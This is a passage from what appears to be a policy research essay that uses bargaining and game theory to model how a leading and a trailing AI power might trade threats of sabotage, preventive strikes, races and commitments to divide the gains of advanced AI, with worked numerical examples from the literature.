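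For example, L might think there is a 60% chance that T's capability would do 40 units of damage and a 40% chance that it would do only 20. T knows which is true. The more capable T would need 14.5 units to refrain from building, and the less capable T would need 4.5. Either would accept an offer of 14.5. If L offers 4.5 instead, the less capable T accepts, but the more capable T rejects the offer and builds, and L loses 19.5. L's average loss from the low offer is 13.5 units, which is less than 14.5, so L makes the low offer and T builds 60% of the time.

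According to the same announcement, a rising state can also benefit when its own weapons become more expensive. If the capability cost 7 units, the capable T would accept 12.5 and the less capable T 2.5. The low offer would now cost L 12.7 on average, so L would make the high offer of 12.5, and T would never build the capability. L's average cost falls from 13.5 to 12.5, and T's average gain rises from 10.5 to 12.5. The capable T loses 2 units, but the less capable T gains 8. Better security at L's laboratories could therefore help both states if it made sabotage more expensive to prepare.

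These bargains require L to know whether T is building. If T could build in secret, it could collect the payments first and then use the capability to demand more. L has a better chance of spotting a new missile factory than a new team of hackers, so paying T not to build missiles would be safer than paying it not to recruit hackers. L might also worry that paying one state would encourage others to announce programmes of their own.

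### Attacking before the capability is ready

L could attack while T's capability is unfinished. Let r be the chance that the attack succeeds and w its cost to L. If the attack fails, T finishes the capability and the two bargain as before. L does better by attacking than by waiting if

19.5r > w

T would recover its 5 units on average only if 19.5(1 − r) were above 5, which means r must be below about 74%. If the attack also damaged other things T values, r would have to be even lower.

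If L's attack has an 80% chance of success and would cost L less than 15.6 units, T can expect L to attack if it starts building, so it won't start. L then doesn't have to attack or pay. In Spaniel's model, the rising state gives up its programme for the same reason when preventive war is credible. If the attack would cost L more than 15.6 units, T knows that L would rather let it finish building than attack, and L must again either defend itself or pay.

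The leading power could easily lose more than that in a preventive attack on a nuclear-armed T. A government may hesitate to attack even a state without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall that the United States weighed a strike on China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

Spoiler capacity is also harder to find than a nuclear programme, because developing malware doesn't require a reactor that satellites can photograph. T can replace a bombed office more easily than an enrichment plant. L's easiest preventive measure is to remove T's agents and software from its own laboratories, which carries little risk of war.

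L's ability to attack may change over time. If L cannot find T's hidden capability today but expects its AI to find it in three years, T has a reason to build at once. L would then have no reason to keep paying T, because it could destroy T's programme. T may therefore refuse an annual payment that it would have accepted if the balance between them were steady.

### When both sides arm

L can build spoiler capacity too, and its investment may be as profitable as T's. Suppose either state can spend 5 units on a capacity that would do 20 units of net harm to the other. Building it shifts 10 units of the settlement from the other state to the builder. The table gives each side's payoff after costs, with T's first.

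| | L does not build | L builds |
|---|---|---|
| T does not build | 6, 94 | −4, 99 |
| T builds | 11, 84 | 1, 89 |

If L doesn't build, T gets 11 by building and 6 by refraining. If L does build, T gets 1 by building and −4 by refraining. T therefore gains 5 units by building whatever L does, and the same is true for L. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which both build and end up with 1 for T and 89 for L, although both would have preferred the 6 and 94 they would get if neither built.

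The two threats cancel out, so the states divide the 100 units as they would have if neither had armed, and each has wasted 5 units. That loss is about a twentieth of L's payoff and five-sixths of T's.

At a cost of 5 units, T would still gain from the race as a whole if its capacity would do at least 10 units more net harm than L's. L has more AI to lose, which favours T, but L may have other targets in T's economy and territory. Both states would gain from a ban on such capacities that each could verify if the two were equally effective, but T would want compensation from L for signing if its own capacity were stronger.

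### Research on arming before talks

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described a related advantage of the weaker side, which he called the paradox of power. In the simplest version of his two-sided model, each side divides its resources between fighting and producing. The sides then split their combined output in proportion to what each put into fighting. The poorer side has little output of its own to protect and a lot of its rival's to contest, so it puts a larger fraction of its resources into fighting.

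If T has 30 units of resources and L has 70, each spends 25 on fighting. They produce 50 units between them and split the output equally, so T catches up with L, but half of their combined resources go to weapons. If T has only 10 units, it spends all of them on fighting and L spends about 22. T then gets 32% of what L produces, or about 22 units, which is more than twice what T started with. Sabotage is weaker than the weapons in this model because it can't seize anything, but a trailing power that builds the capacity for it also gives up little.

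Anbarci and colleagues found that the waste also depends on how much influence the bargaining rule gives to threats. If threats have less than half the influence that Nash's rule gives them, the race between L and T stops, because the capacity brings in less than the 5 units it costs. In the laboratory experiment with single demands, each unit of net harm moved the settlement by only 0.2 units. At that rate, the capacity would bring in 4 units and neither state would build. When bargainers could exchange offers freely, the figure was 0.3. At that rate, the capacity would bring in 6 units and both states would still build.

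Better diplomacy can increase the waste. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) treats a destructive war as the punishment for entering a dispute. An institution that makes war less likely also makes this punishment milder, so states may arm more. In the paper's model, the availability of direct peace talks makes peace more likely when states' strength is already fixed, but leads to more war when states can choose how heavily to arm.

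Better diplomacy could make T more likely to escalate. If talks have a 20% chance of failing, T would lose 2 units by building the means to escalate, so it doesn't build them. If better diplomacy cut that chance to 10%, T would gain 2.75 units by building them, and the risk that T carries out its threat would rise from zero to 10%.

Meirowitz and colleagues also found a form of third-party mediation that avoids this problem. It settles disputes effectively and keeps arming to a minimum. A well-designed mediator could therefore discourage T from investing in threats, whereas a hotline or summit between L and T might encourage it. The result comes from a simple model of war in general, and nobody has shown that two AI powers would accept such a mediator.

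### Why sabotage can be an equilibrium

In the race between L and T, both states pay for weapons that neither uses. The outcome is worse in Root's (2026) *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, which models the United States and China as players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so in equilibrium both choose sabotage.

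This result depends on each country doing best when it alone sabotages, next best when both cooperate, worse when both sabotage, and worst when only its rival does. Real sabotage may not fit this order, because L's programme is so much larger than T's that L might gain less from wrecking T's than it would lose from retaliation. Even when the order holds, Nash's bargainers avoid sabotage because, unlike players in a prisoner's dilemma, they can sign a binding agreement and share the growth that cooperation produces.

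Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each intensifies the rivalry. Cooperation to stop AGI from proliferating becomes possible only when he adds risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misalignment or the spread of dangerous systems.

An earlier RAND model makes the role of shared danger more precise. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that each choose either a baseline pace or a faster, riskier one. The country that develops AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If they choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose R.

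A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of being first and loses R. If the gain is larger than R, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If R is larger, the game has two equilibria, one in which both countries keep to the baseline pace and one in which both accelerate. Each country then prefers restraint, provided it expects the other to do the same.

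Suppose A is 90, B is 10 and x is 30%. Two countries at the baseline pace can expect 50 units each. With a shared cost of 10, a country that accelerates alone can expect 56, so both accelerate and end up with 40. With a shared cost of 20, a country that accelerates alone can expect only 46, so neither wants to accelerate first. If one does, the other should follow, since it would get 30 by accelerating and 14 by holding back.

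Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. They find that restraint is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, because the returns from ordinary AI progress then matter more. In the example with a shared cost of 10, a country that accelerates alone gains 6 extra units if AGI arrives. To offset that gain, the baseline pace must bring the country 0.67 units more than accelerating would in each round without AGI if the chance of arrival is 10% per round, and 6 units more if the chance is 50%. This calculation assumes that each country keeps to one pace throughout. If countries can instead punish a violation by accelerating permanently, restraint can also survive when each round matters little and mutual restraint brings better returns before AGI arrives than mutual acceleration does. Each country must then be able to detect the other's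 violations.

So repetition can help in this model, whereas it makes matters worse in Root's. One difference is that Abraham and colleagues leave out sabotage, so a country can reduce its rival's chance of success only by running faster. Their countries are also identical, so neither is a trailing power with a special reason to spoil the race.

Other papers are more hopeful about restraint. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest, depending mainly on how much the state thinks it would lose if the AI escaped human control. It also cites signs that states' estimates of this loss are rising. These conclusions are compatible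 with Root's one-shot result if the shared danger is large enough to change the order of the payoffs.

If shared danger leads L to slow down, T has less to gain from spoiler capacity, because the programme it could threaten is worth less. But if T cares less about the danger than L does, it could threaten to race ahead recklessly instead of threatening sabotage, because racing would hurt L more than T.

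### A last chance to strike

In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a trailing superpower may attack because it expects to lose everything if it waits. The model assumes that AI systems take over the main work of AI research, so the state with the best AI also improves fastest, and its lead can only grow until it is decisive over all other states. It also assumes that no international agreement prevents dangerous AI development.

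Under these assumptions, the race has three possible outcomes: one superpower achieves permanent dominance, humanity loses control of the AI, or a trailing superpower attacks the leader's programme and starts a war between major powers. The attack is likely if AI progress is easy to predict or the leader fails to hide its progress, because the trailing state can then see that it has one last chance to act.

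Suppose that T would lose its independence if L won, and would end up with −50 units instead of 2. A strike would lower T's payoff by 35 units, as in the escalation example. T would end up with −33 if the strike stopped L's programme and −85 if it failed. Striking is better than waiting only if its chance of success is above about 67%. If T expected to keep its 2 units whatever L achieved, it would never give up 35 to strike.

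T's response therefore depends mostly on whether it believes L's lead will become decisive. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers it far from clear that any state could gain such an advantage, since the leader would have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation to a tolerable level. Fearon's argument that nuclear deterrence will survive AI, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, supports the same doubt. But T might believe otherwise and attack out of fear of an advantage that L could never have achieved. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that adversaries may be tempted into preventive conflict to stop the United States from acquiring powerful AI alone.

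The December 2025 model makes much weaker predictions if AI research doesn't become automated. Progress might level off first, and many other factors would then affect which state prevailed. T would have no obvious last moment to strike and could keep bargaining as the technology developed.

The assumption that states reach no agreement matters as much as the decisive lead. In Nash's model, L would offer T enough to make a strike unattractive, because a war would destroy far more than L would give up. A war game that Katzke and Futerman cite provides some evidence that the lack of an agreement matters. Runners-up in the race regularly went to war with the leader, partly because, according to the account of the game, no treaty would protect other states' autonomy once the most powerful AI was in use. T would need to believe that L would still honour such a treaty after winning the race.

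L could also try to hide how far it has advanced, so that T doesn't know when its last chance to strike would be. This might prevent a well-timed attack, but if T overestimated L's progress, it might strike while there was still plenty of time to negotiate.

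## What division of the long-term future does the model predict?

Nash's model predicts what L and T will each receive if they reach an agreement and keep it. The 100 units now represent all the resources that advanced AI could bring within human reach, including those of other stars, so one unit is 1% of the long-term future.

### Why threats bring T about half at most

Suppose each state values its last unit as much as its first, and the two can transfer units without loss. T gets 6 units if neither side makes a threat, and 25.5 if T has the sabotage capability. If T could destroy everything that either state stood to gain, both would have nothing if bargaining broke down, so they would split the 100 units equally.

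By the half-sum, half-difference formula, T can get more than half only if it would do better than L if talks failed. If T threatened an attack that would wipe out L's 90 units and spare T's 2, T would get 51 units. To get much more, T would have to threaten things that L values apart from AI. If a breakdown would leave L with −20 units and T with 0, T would get 60.

Few states could come close to these figures. Destroying L's whole programme would probably take a major war, in which T would lose far more than the 2 units it expects from AI. If T lost 35 units in the war, threatening it would bring T 33.5 units. L could lower that figure with threats of its own.

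A deal made under threat can also leave L worse off than having no deal and no threats. In the sabotage example, L accepts 74.5 units, although it would have had 90 if both states had gone their own way. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) shows that Nash's threats can have this effect in general. Treutlein studies cooperation between civilisations too far apart to communicate, and he thinks coercion should have no role there because nobody can make an explicit threat. That reason doesn't apply to L and T, which can threaten each other explicitly.

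### Shares that follow the chance of winning

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues instead that a compromise would give each side a say in proportion to its chance of winning if the two fought. He imagines two movements racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, after which the winner could impose its values on the whole future. Each movement's chance of winning would depend roughly on its money, political influence and technology, and on how much it could still grow. A weak movement with good prospects should therefore be slow to settle, much as the founders of a promising company might refuse an early offer.

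Tomasik supports this rule by citing Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 article on why states fight when they could negotiate. But Fearon derives a range of acceptable settlements and does not single one out. In his example, two people can share $100 if they agree on a split. Otherwise, each can pay $20 to fight for a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

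In general, a state will accept any share above its chance of winning a war minus the damage it would suffer in one, and its rival will concede any share up to that chance plus the damage the rival would suffer. The settlement therefore has to be close to the chance of winning if war would do little damage. If war would be very destructive, the range of possible settlements is wide, and knowing the chance of winning does little to predict the settlement.

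Nash's rule gives the midpoint of Fearon's range. T's share is its chance of winning plus half the amount by which L's cost of war exceeds T's. Suppose 100 units are at stake and T has a 5% chance of winning. If war would cost each side 2 units, T gets 5 units, as Tomasik's rule predicts. If war would cost L 60 units and T 20, T gets 25. Tomasik's rule therefore works when the costs of conflict are small or equal. Spoiler capacity makes them unequal, so it can raise T's share without improving T's chance of winning.

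### Settling before the odds are clear

Each side's chance of winning matters in a different way if the states bargain before they know who will win. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle the arrival of advanced AI, considers such a deal between the United States and China in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). In its example, without a deal, one state gains a decisive advantage and controls 10,000 units of resources, while the other is left with 1 unit. Both states have logarithmic utility, which means that each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to them. Going from 1 unit to 10 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

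At even odds, the gamble is worth no more to either state than a guaranteed 100 units, so both would accept any split that gave each more than 1% of the total. As one state pulls ahead, the range of acceptable deals shrinks. Forethought calculates that both would accept an equal split until the leader's chance of winning reaches about 92%.

Nash's rule selects one split from the range. At even odds, it gives each state half. T gets about 11.5% if L has a 90% chance of winning, and about 1.5% if L has a 99% chance. These shares are close to T's chance of winning, so Tomasik's rule also works well here, although for a different reason. A state with logarithmic utility and a poor chance of winning gains a lot from any deal, which weakens its bargaining position.

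A trailing power could therefore get a large share without any spoiler capacity if it settled while the race was still close. Forethought finds that delay leaves the two states jointly worse off, because the value of a deal is expected to fall as the odds become clearer. The trailing state has more reason to settle early, while the leader has some reason to wait, so T may have to offer L a larger share to make it sign now.

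Threats are also less effective in this setting. Suppose L has a 90% chance of winning, and T can ensure that a breakdown destroys nine-tenths of whatever the winner would control. If both states valued resources linearly, this threat would raise T's share from 10% to 46%. With logarithmic utility, T's share rises only from 11.5% to about 27%, because the winner would still have 1,000 units, which it values three-quarters as much as 10,000.

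### When extra resources are worth less and less

The two states need not value resources in the same way. Suppose L values them linearly, and T gets nothing if talks fail. Let a be the fraction of the future that L would lose in that case, whether through the ordinary costs of a race or through an attack by T. If the agreement gives T a fraction x, L gains a − x compared with a breakdown. Nash's rule then chooses the x that maximises

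(a − x) × u(x)

where u(x) is the value of the share to T. If T's utility is linear, the answer is x = a/2. If it is the square root of T's share, so that four times the resources are only twice as good, the answer is x = a/3. As in the earlier square-root example, diminishing returns make T settle for less.

Suppose T has no use for more than 0.1% of all resources. It gets the full 0.1% as long as a is at least 0.2%.

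| Part of the future L would lose (a) | T's utility is linear | T's utility is the square root of its share | T wants only 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 16.7% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 33.3% | 0.1% |

The rows match the three cases in the linear example. L would keep 90 units after a breakdown without an attack, 50 if T used the sabotage capability, and none if T destroyed everything. The shares in the linear column differ slightly from 6, 25.5 and 50 because T now keeps nothing after a breakdown.

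An easily satisfied T has no reason to invest in spoiler capacity, because L would lose a tenth of the future from the race alone, which is fifty times what T needs to get everything it wants. A T with linear utility, however, gains 20 percentage points by raising a from 0.1 to 0.5, and another 25 by raising it to 1.

With square-root utility, T has a strong reason to acquire a little leverage but only a weak reason to add much more. Raising a from zero to 0.01 gives T a third of 1% of all resources, which provides 5.8% of the utility it would get from having everything. Raising a from 0.5 to 0.51 adds only 0.4 percentage points. If both steps required the same spending, the first would yield about 14 times as much utility.

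These results don't depend heavily on Nash's rule. Anbarci and colleagues also studied a rule by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Under that rule, a T with linear utility still gets a/2, and one with square-root utility gets about 0.38a instead of a/3. An easily satisfied T would do worse, since L would only have to give it nearly all of its 0.1%.

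T's share also depends on how L values resources. If L's utility is the square root of its share and T's is linear, T gets about 5%, 26% and 67% in the three rows. The last figure is well above half, even though both states would have nothing after a breakdown. L concedes more because it has more to lose than to gain from bargaining hard. The ceiling of about half therefore applies only when both states' utility is linear in their shares.

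A leader that wants very little could be almost impossible to pressure by destroying resources. If L wanted only 10% of the future, it would not care about an attack that left it with half. T would have to threaten that last 10%, or something else L valued. But L could give up the other 90% without losing anything it wanted, so T might get it by offering L a small favour.

Tomasik also considers agents that value each extra unit of resources more than the last. He imagines one that thinks a happy brain's value grows with the square of its size. It would rather have a 50% chance of all the matter in the reachable universe than a guaranteed half, because half the matter would be worth only a quarter as much. A T like this could still bargain with L by agreeing to a lottery, and under Nash's rule it would have an a/2 chance of receiving everything. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

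### Do states want more than they could ever use?

T's share and its reason to invest in threats thus depend on whether its aims grow with cosmic resources. Nobody has measured this for any state, and the available arguments support different answers.

Fearon assumes that leaders would prefer half of a prize for certain to an even chance of winning all of it. He finds this plausible because leaders normally want to keep the territory and power they have, though he names Hitler as a possible exception. This gives some reason to expect diminishing returns, but it concerns the stakes of ordinary wars. A government that would not gamble its own territory might still want as many distant galaxies as it could get. Forethought's logarithmic utility is also an assumption, made to work out an example.

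Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, examines whether people with different values could together bring about an excellent future. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect people to satisfy their ordinary wants first, since more money soon stops improving comfort and security. A person millions of times richer than anyone today would then spend most of the extra money on whatever want is hardest to exhaust.

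That want might be altruistic, such as creating as many good lives as possible. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that selfish wants can be just as hard to exhaust. Someone might want thousands of blissful copies of themselves, a collection of galaxies, or larger monuments than a rival has. They estimate that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their $16 trillion without spending any of the capital, and that these billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. The billionaires probably reinvest most of the rest. So great wealth doesn't seem to make people much more generous or end their interest in getting richer, though they may want the money for influence or out of habit.

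The same reasoning could apply to a country where most citizens would be content with a tiny fraction of the future but a small group wanted as much as possible. Once the majority had all it needed, the country would bargain further only on behalf of that group. T would then act like a state with linear aims, unless its government ignored the group or thought its demands were not worth a conflict.

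Rivalry over status would make the outcome worse. If T cared only about how its share compared with L's, any damage to L would count as a gain for T. Cooperation would offer no gains, and T would have a motive to attack even if it expected no bargain to follow.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that the timing of a bargain can affect what people ask for. If it took place now, a few goods that people soon have enough of might give many of them most of what they want. Once they were very rich, only their most expansive wants would be left, and no small share would satisfy those. In the table, T might move from the right column towards the left as it grew richer. An agreement that gave T 0.1% of all resources might be easy to reach today, but that share might be far too little for it a century later.

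### Trade, compromise and threats to destroy value

The calculations so far treat the future as a single quantity to divide. If L and T want different things, both can get more than the percentages suggest. In Tomasik's example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering of wild animals. If each movement has an even chance of winning and the winner takes all, each can expect 50% of what it wants. But the welfarists might spare the large animals and the variety of species that ecologists care about most. Tomasik suggests that each side could then be certain of getting about 60% of what it wants.

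Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine one group that wants a pleasant society in the Milky Way and another that wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy lives. The first could take the Milky Way and the second everything else, and both would be almost completely satisfied. Trade can also work if one group values nearby resources and the other doesn't mind distance, or if one is impatient and the other can wait. Some resources might serve two groups at once. For example, people who care only about happiness and people who care mainly about wisdom could build a society that was both happy and wise.

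If T has aims of this kind, it could get nearly everything it wants while L gives up little. T might still need some leverage, since L would otherwise have no reason to give up anything, but a very small amount could be enough.

Trade achieves much less if both sides want as much as possible of the same thing. Moorhouse and MacAskill think large gains are unlikely between groups that value resources in proportion to their quantity, because each would usually do best by using its own share in its own way. Similar values can make this problem worse. Two groups that both want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods, have less to trade than either would have with a group of environmentalists. Two states that each wanted to settle most of the galaxies under its own flag would also have little to trade. They would again be dividing 100 units, and threats would be as useful as in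 the linear model.

Moorhouse and MacAskill regard threats as one of the main dangers to a future based on compromise. A party could threaten to destroy something useful, or to create something that the other considers terrible. For example, someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat a great many of them to extract resources from someone who does. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that a threat to create something terrible usually gives more leverage than a threat to destroy something good, for the same loss to the party making it.

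Such a threat can lift T's share well above half. Destroying L's whole programme takes 90 units from L and leaves it with nothing. If T could also cause harm that L considered as bad as losing another 50 units, L would have −50 after a breakdown. T would have nothing after a breakdown, so it would get 75 units in the bargain. If L could do the same to T, the threats would cancel out and each would get 50, as before.

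Nash's bargainers never carry out their threats, but in practice some threats might fail to work and be carried out. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate what would happen if carrying out threats used up 1% of all resources. The value of the future falls by only two percentage points if bad outcomes count as heavily as good ones, but the future as a whole becomes worse than nothing if the worst outcomes count a hundred times as heavily.

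Threats could shift resources towards the people most willing to make them, even if they are never carried out. If those with the best values refused to threaten anyone, they might lose most of what they had to extortion. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is worth trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires large sacrifices, but they doubt that a legal system that reliably prevented them would be both stable and acceptable to everyone. They say they have not studied the subject in depth, and that other researchers are reluctant to publish on it because discussion might make threats more likely.

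Their essay also recommends giving a small fraction of all resources to groups that are easy to satisfy. L could follow this advice out of self-interest. If T would be content with 0.1% of the future, L could offer it that much at the start, giving up very little and removing T's reason to build anything dangerous.

### Several powers

Real negotiations over AI would involve more than two states. For such cases, Kohlberg and Neyman calculate the threat power of every group the parties could form against everyone else, treating each side as a single player. A party's share is the average threat power of the groups that include it, with each group size weighted equally. For two parties, this gives the same result as Nash's formula.

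In the regulator example, a single party can block the output of a large population. Suppose this blocker forms a group with a fraction f of the population. If the blocker allows production, the group gets f of the total and everyone else gets 1 − f, a difference of 2f − 1 in the group's favor. If f is less than half, this difference is negative, so the group does better to block production and make it zero. The average difference over all values of f from 0 to 1 is a quarter. The blocker therefore gets about 25% of the total, and each of the others gives up a quarter of what it produces.

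The blocker's share is larger when there are fewer parties. It is half with two parties in total, 44% with three, 37.5% with four and 30% with ten.

If two parties can each block production, they get about 42% between them. If production needs the consent of only one of them, they get only about 8%, because the rest can turn to the other if one refuses. With three parties, the corresponding figures are 53% and 3%. Kohlberg and Neyman show that as the number of parties who can each block production grows, those parties together get nearly everything.

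These figures apply when the benefits start out spread evenly over a large population. In a race for AI, a single leader might hold nearly all of them. Kohlberg and Neyman's formula gives different results in that case, which the table compares with their original figures. In both columns, the spoilers lose nothing by blocking, and they would get nothing if they neither blocked nor made a deal.

| Who can stop the programme | Spoilers' total share if L alone would hold the benefits | Spoilers' total share if many parties would hold them |
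|---|---|---|
| One spoiler | 50% | 25% |
| Either of two spoilers, acting alone | 67% | 42% |
| Two spoilers, but only if both act | 33% | 8% |

A single spoiler does better against one leader than against several because a sole leader, L, has the whole prize to lose. Other states with no benefits and no means to interfere do not affect the result.

The second row applies to two states with independent means of sabotage. If China and Russia could each wreck an American programme without the other's help, the United States would need an agreement with both, and each of the three would get a third. The arrival of the second spoiler would reduce the first spoiler's share and L's share by 17 percentage points each, so a spoiler has almost as much reason as L to keep others from acquiring the same power.

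The last row describes two spoilers who can stop the programme only by acting together. This is the case when two countries can each supply L with all the advanced chips it needs, since L can buy from one if the other refuses to sell. L's share rises from 50% to 67% when a second supplier appears, whereas a second saboteur would cut it to 33%. The row also applies to two states whose attacks would work only in combination.

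Even 33% may overstate the share that overlapping spoilers would get. L and one supplier could run the programme by themselves and keep the 17% that the formula gives the other supplier. The excluded supplier would then offer L better terms, and competition between the two could drive both shares towards zero. Treutlein raises this problem for Nash's own solution, which can also give a group of parties less than they could get by leaving the general agreement and cooperating among themselves. Independent saboteurs don't face this problem, because L gains nothing from an agreement that leaves either of them out.

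Self-harm reduces all these shares. If a lone spoiler suffers harm equal to 30% of the damage it does by blocking (c = 0.3), its share of a widely spread total is multiplied by (1 − c)² and falls from 25% to about 12%. Against a single leader, the factor is only 1 − c, so the spoiler gets 35% instead of 50%, and two independent spoilers with the same self-harm together get 47% instead of 67%.

The formula gives extreme results when spoiler capacity is cheap and L cannot defend itself. With one leader and k independent saboteurs who lose nothing by attacking, each receives 100/(k + 1) units. If the capacity cost each saboteur 5 units, as many as 18 states could profit from building it. L and each saboteur would then receive about 5.3 units, and the 18 states would have spent 90 units on weapons they never used. L would surely strengthen its defences or give up the programme long before then.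 Predictions for many spoilers are therefore much less reliable than those for one or two, unless the model includes what L would do to stop them.

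## What remains if the threats are not binding?

All these shares depend on what a trailing power would do if talks failed. Nash assumed that each party must then carry out its threat. In the sabotage example, T would have 2 units if it left L's programme alone and 1 unit if it attacked. An attack could no longer win concessions by then, so T would hold back if it were free to choose.

L can work this out in advance. If it expects no attack, its disagreement payoff is still 90 units, and T settles for 6 units instead of 25.5. T has also spent 5 units on the capability, so it ends up with 1 unit, less than the 2 it would have had with no capability and no agreement.

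*Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) studies a threatener who can carry out a threat only once and cannot commit to doing so. If carrying it out would leave the threatener any worse off, the threat extracts no money from the victim. The same reasoning undermines L's counter-threats. In the earlier example, L could do 15 units of harm to T but would lose 3 units itself, and if bargaining broke down, L would have no more reason to accept that loss than T would have to attack.

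### How a government can bind itself

Schelling (1956) discusses threats of this kind in *An Essay on Bargaining*. The threatener never wants to carry out the threat but does want to bind itself to do so, because it loses nothing if the threat succeeds.

His main illustration is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $19,000 would now leave him worse off than losing the house. If the seller knows about the bet and still wants to sell, she has to accept $16,000.

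T needs a similar penalty for backing down, and it has to be larger than the harm T would suffer by attacking. A threat of sabotage is therefore much easier to make binding than a threat of escalation to war. Sabotage would harm T by 1 unit, so any penalty above that is enough. Escalation to war would harm T by 35 units, and few governments could arrange to lose more than that by staying at peace.

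Reputation can serve as the penalty. Suppose T expects to negotiate later with another leading state, and a successful threat there would again be worth 19.5 units. T loses 1 unit by carrying out today's threat, so doing so is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success next time by more than about 5 percentage points. T could also hand the decision to officers whose careers depend on following their orders and who bear none of the wider losses. Or it could give up control altogether, like a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop, so that the other driver has to give way.

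Each method has a weakness. The seller of the house could pay the third party to cancel the bet. Giving up control makes accidents more likely. Reputation works only if other states can see both the threat and whether T carried it out, so T cannot stake its reputation on covert sabotage that nobody could trace. Schelling adds in *The Art of Commitment* that nations have made threats sincerely and then changed their minds when the time came to act.

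L can bind itself too. Schelling imagines two bargainers who negotiate by post and whose offers become final once signed. If their letters cross, both are bound to incompatible positions and there is no sale.

He also considers a world where any statement can be binding. In that world, the first party to make a final demand wins. If T had bound itself to attack if there was no deal, and then made the first final demand, L would accept anything that left it with more than 50 units, so T could get almost 50. If L made the first final demand instead, T would accept anything above 1. Nash's figure of 25.5 is halfway between 1 and 50 because the parties in his model first bind themselves to their threats and then make their demands simultaneously.

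### Threats in small pieces

The French diplomat Chevalier d'Eon held copies of Louis XV's secret correspondence, including preparations for an invasion of Britain. Publishing all of it would have made d'Eon a traitor in both countries, so the French court at first ignored d'Eon's threat to do so. D'Eon then published a pamphlet with a few extracts and vague hints. The court gave in, paid d'Eon an allowance and let the diplomat stay in London.

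*A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) explains how a threat can work without commitment. In the model, war would hurt both sides, and the aggressor can take a visible step that starts a war with some probability. In one equilibrium, the victim keeps paying because the aggressor would answer any missed payment with such a step. The aggressor would take that risk because the victim would stop paying for good if a missed payment went unanswered. The aggressor can extract almost everything that peace is worth to the victim.

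Suppose T can either settle for 6 units or take a risky step that wins all 25.5 units unless it sets off the full attack. With the sabotage capability, T would take the step if the chance of a full attack were below about 80%. With escalation, which brings T 18.5 units if it succeeds and −33 if it leads to war, the chance of war would have to be below about 24%.

Sabotage is easy to divide into small attacks, since T could disable one data centre for a day before threatening the rest. But L has to know that T was responsible, and each attack gives L a chance to find and fix the weakness T used. The model also has an equilibrium in which the victim expects no attack and pays nothing, and the aggressor doesn't attack.

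### Attacks while the dispute lasts

In Nash's game, if talks fail, they fail for good. Real disputes can last for years, and a party that attacks partway through may still gain from the attack.

Houba and Wen (2007), in *Extreme Equilibria in a General Negotiation Model*, analyse two parties who take turns making offers. After each rejection they play a conflict game, which determines what they receive until the next offer. A harmful action counts only if the party that takes it gains at least as much in later rounds as it loses in the current one. If δ is the weight a party gives to the future and 1 − δ the weight it gives to the current round, this means

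(1 − δ) × loss now ≤ δ × gain later

Suppose L and T receive their payoffs gradually, with totals of 90 and 2 if they never agree, or 50 and 1 if T also keeps attacking. If both are very patient and discount the future equally, T's share can be anything from 6 to 26 units. T gets 6 if both expect that attacks would win nothing, so T never attacks. It can get 26 if it attacks whenever L rejects one of its offers, which leads L to accept. This is slightly more than Nash's 25.5 because T doesn't attack after rejecting an offer from L, and so avoids harming itself in those rounds. If attacking would preserve a share of 26 and holding back would reduce it to 6, T would attack even if it gave the future a weight of only 5%.

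The range is wide, and patience alone doesn't determine where the two states will settle within it. Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, also found that Nash's game gives different results without commitment. They could recover Nash's results only by adding assumptions, which they concluded were already implicit in the standard analysis.

Abreu and Pearce offer a reason to expect an outcome near the top of the range. In 2015, they extended their argument for Nash's solution to parties who deal with each other repeatedly and can sign an enforceable contract, a setting in which they consider enforcing threats much less problematic. Their 2007 model, in which each party has a small chance of being truly obstinate, helps to explain why. If a rational T stopped attacking, it would reveal that it wasn't obstinate, and it could then do no better than accept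 L's offer. T therefore has a reason to keep attacking that doesn't depend on any earlier promise.

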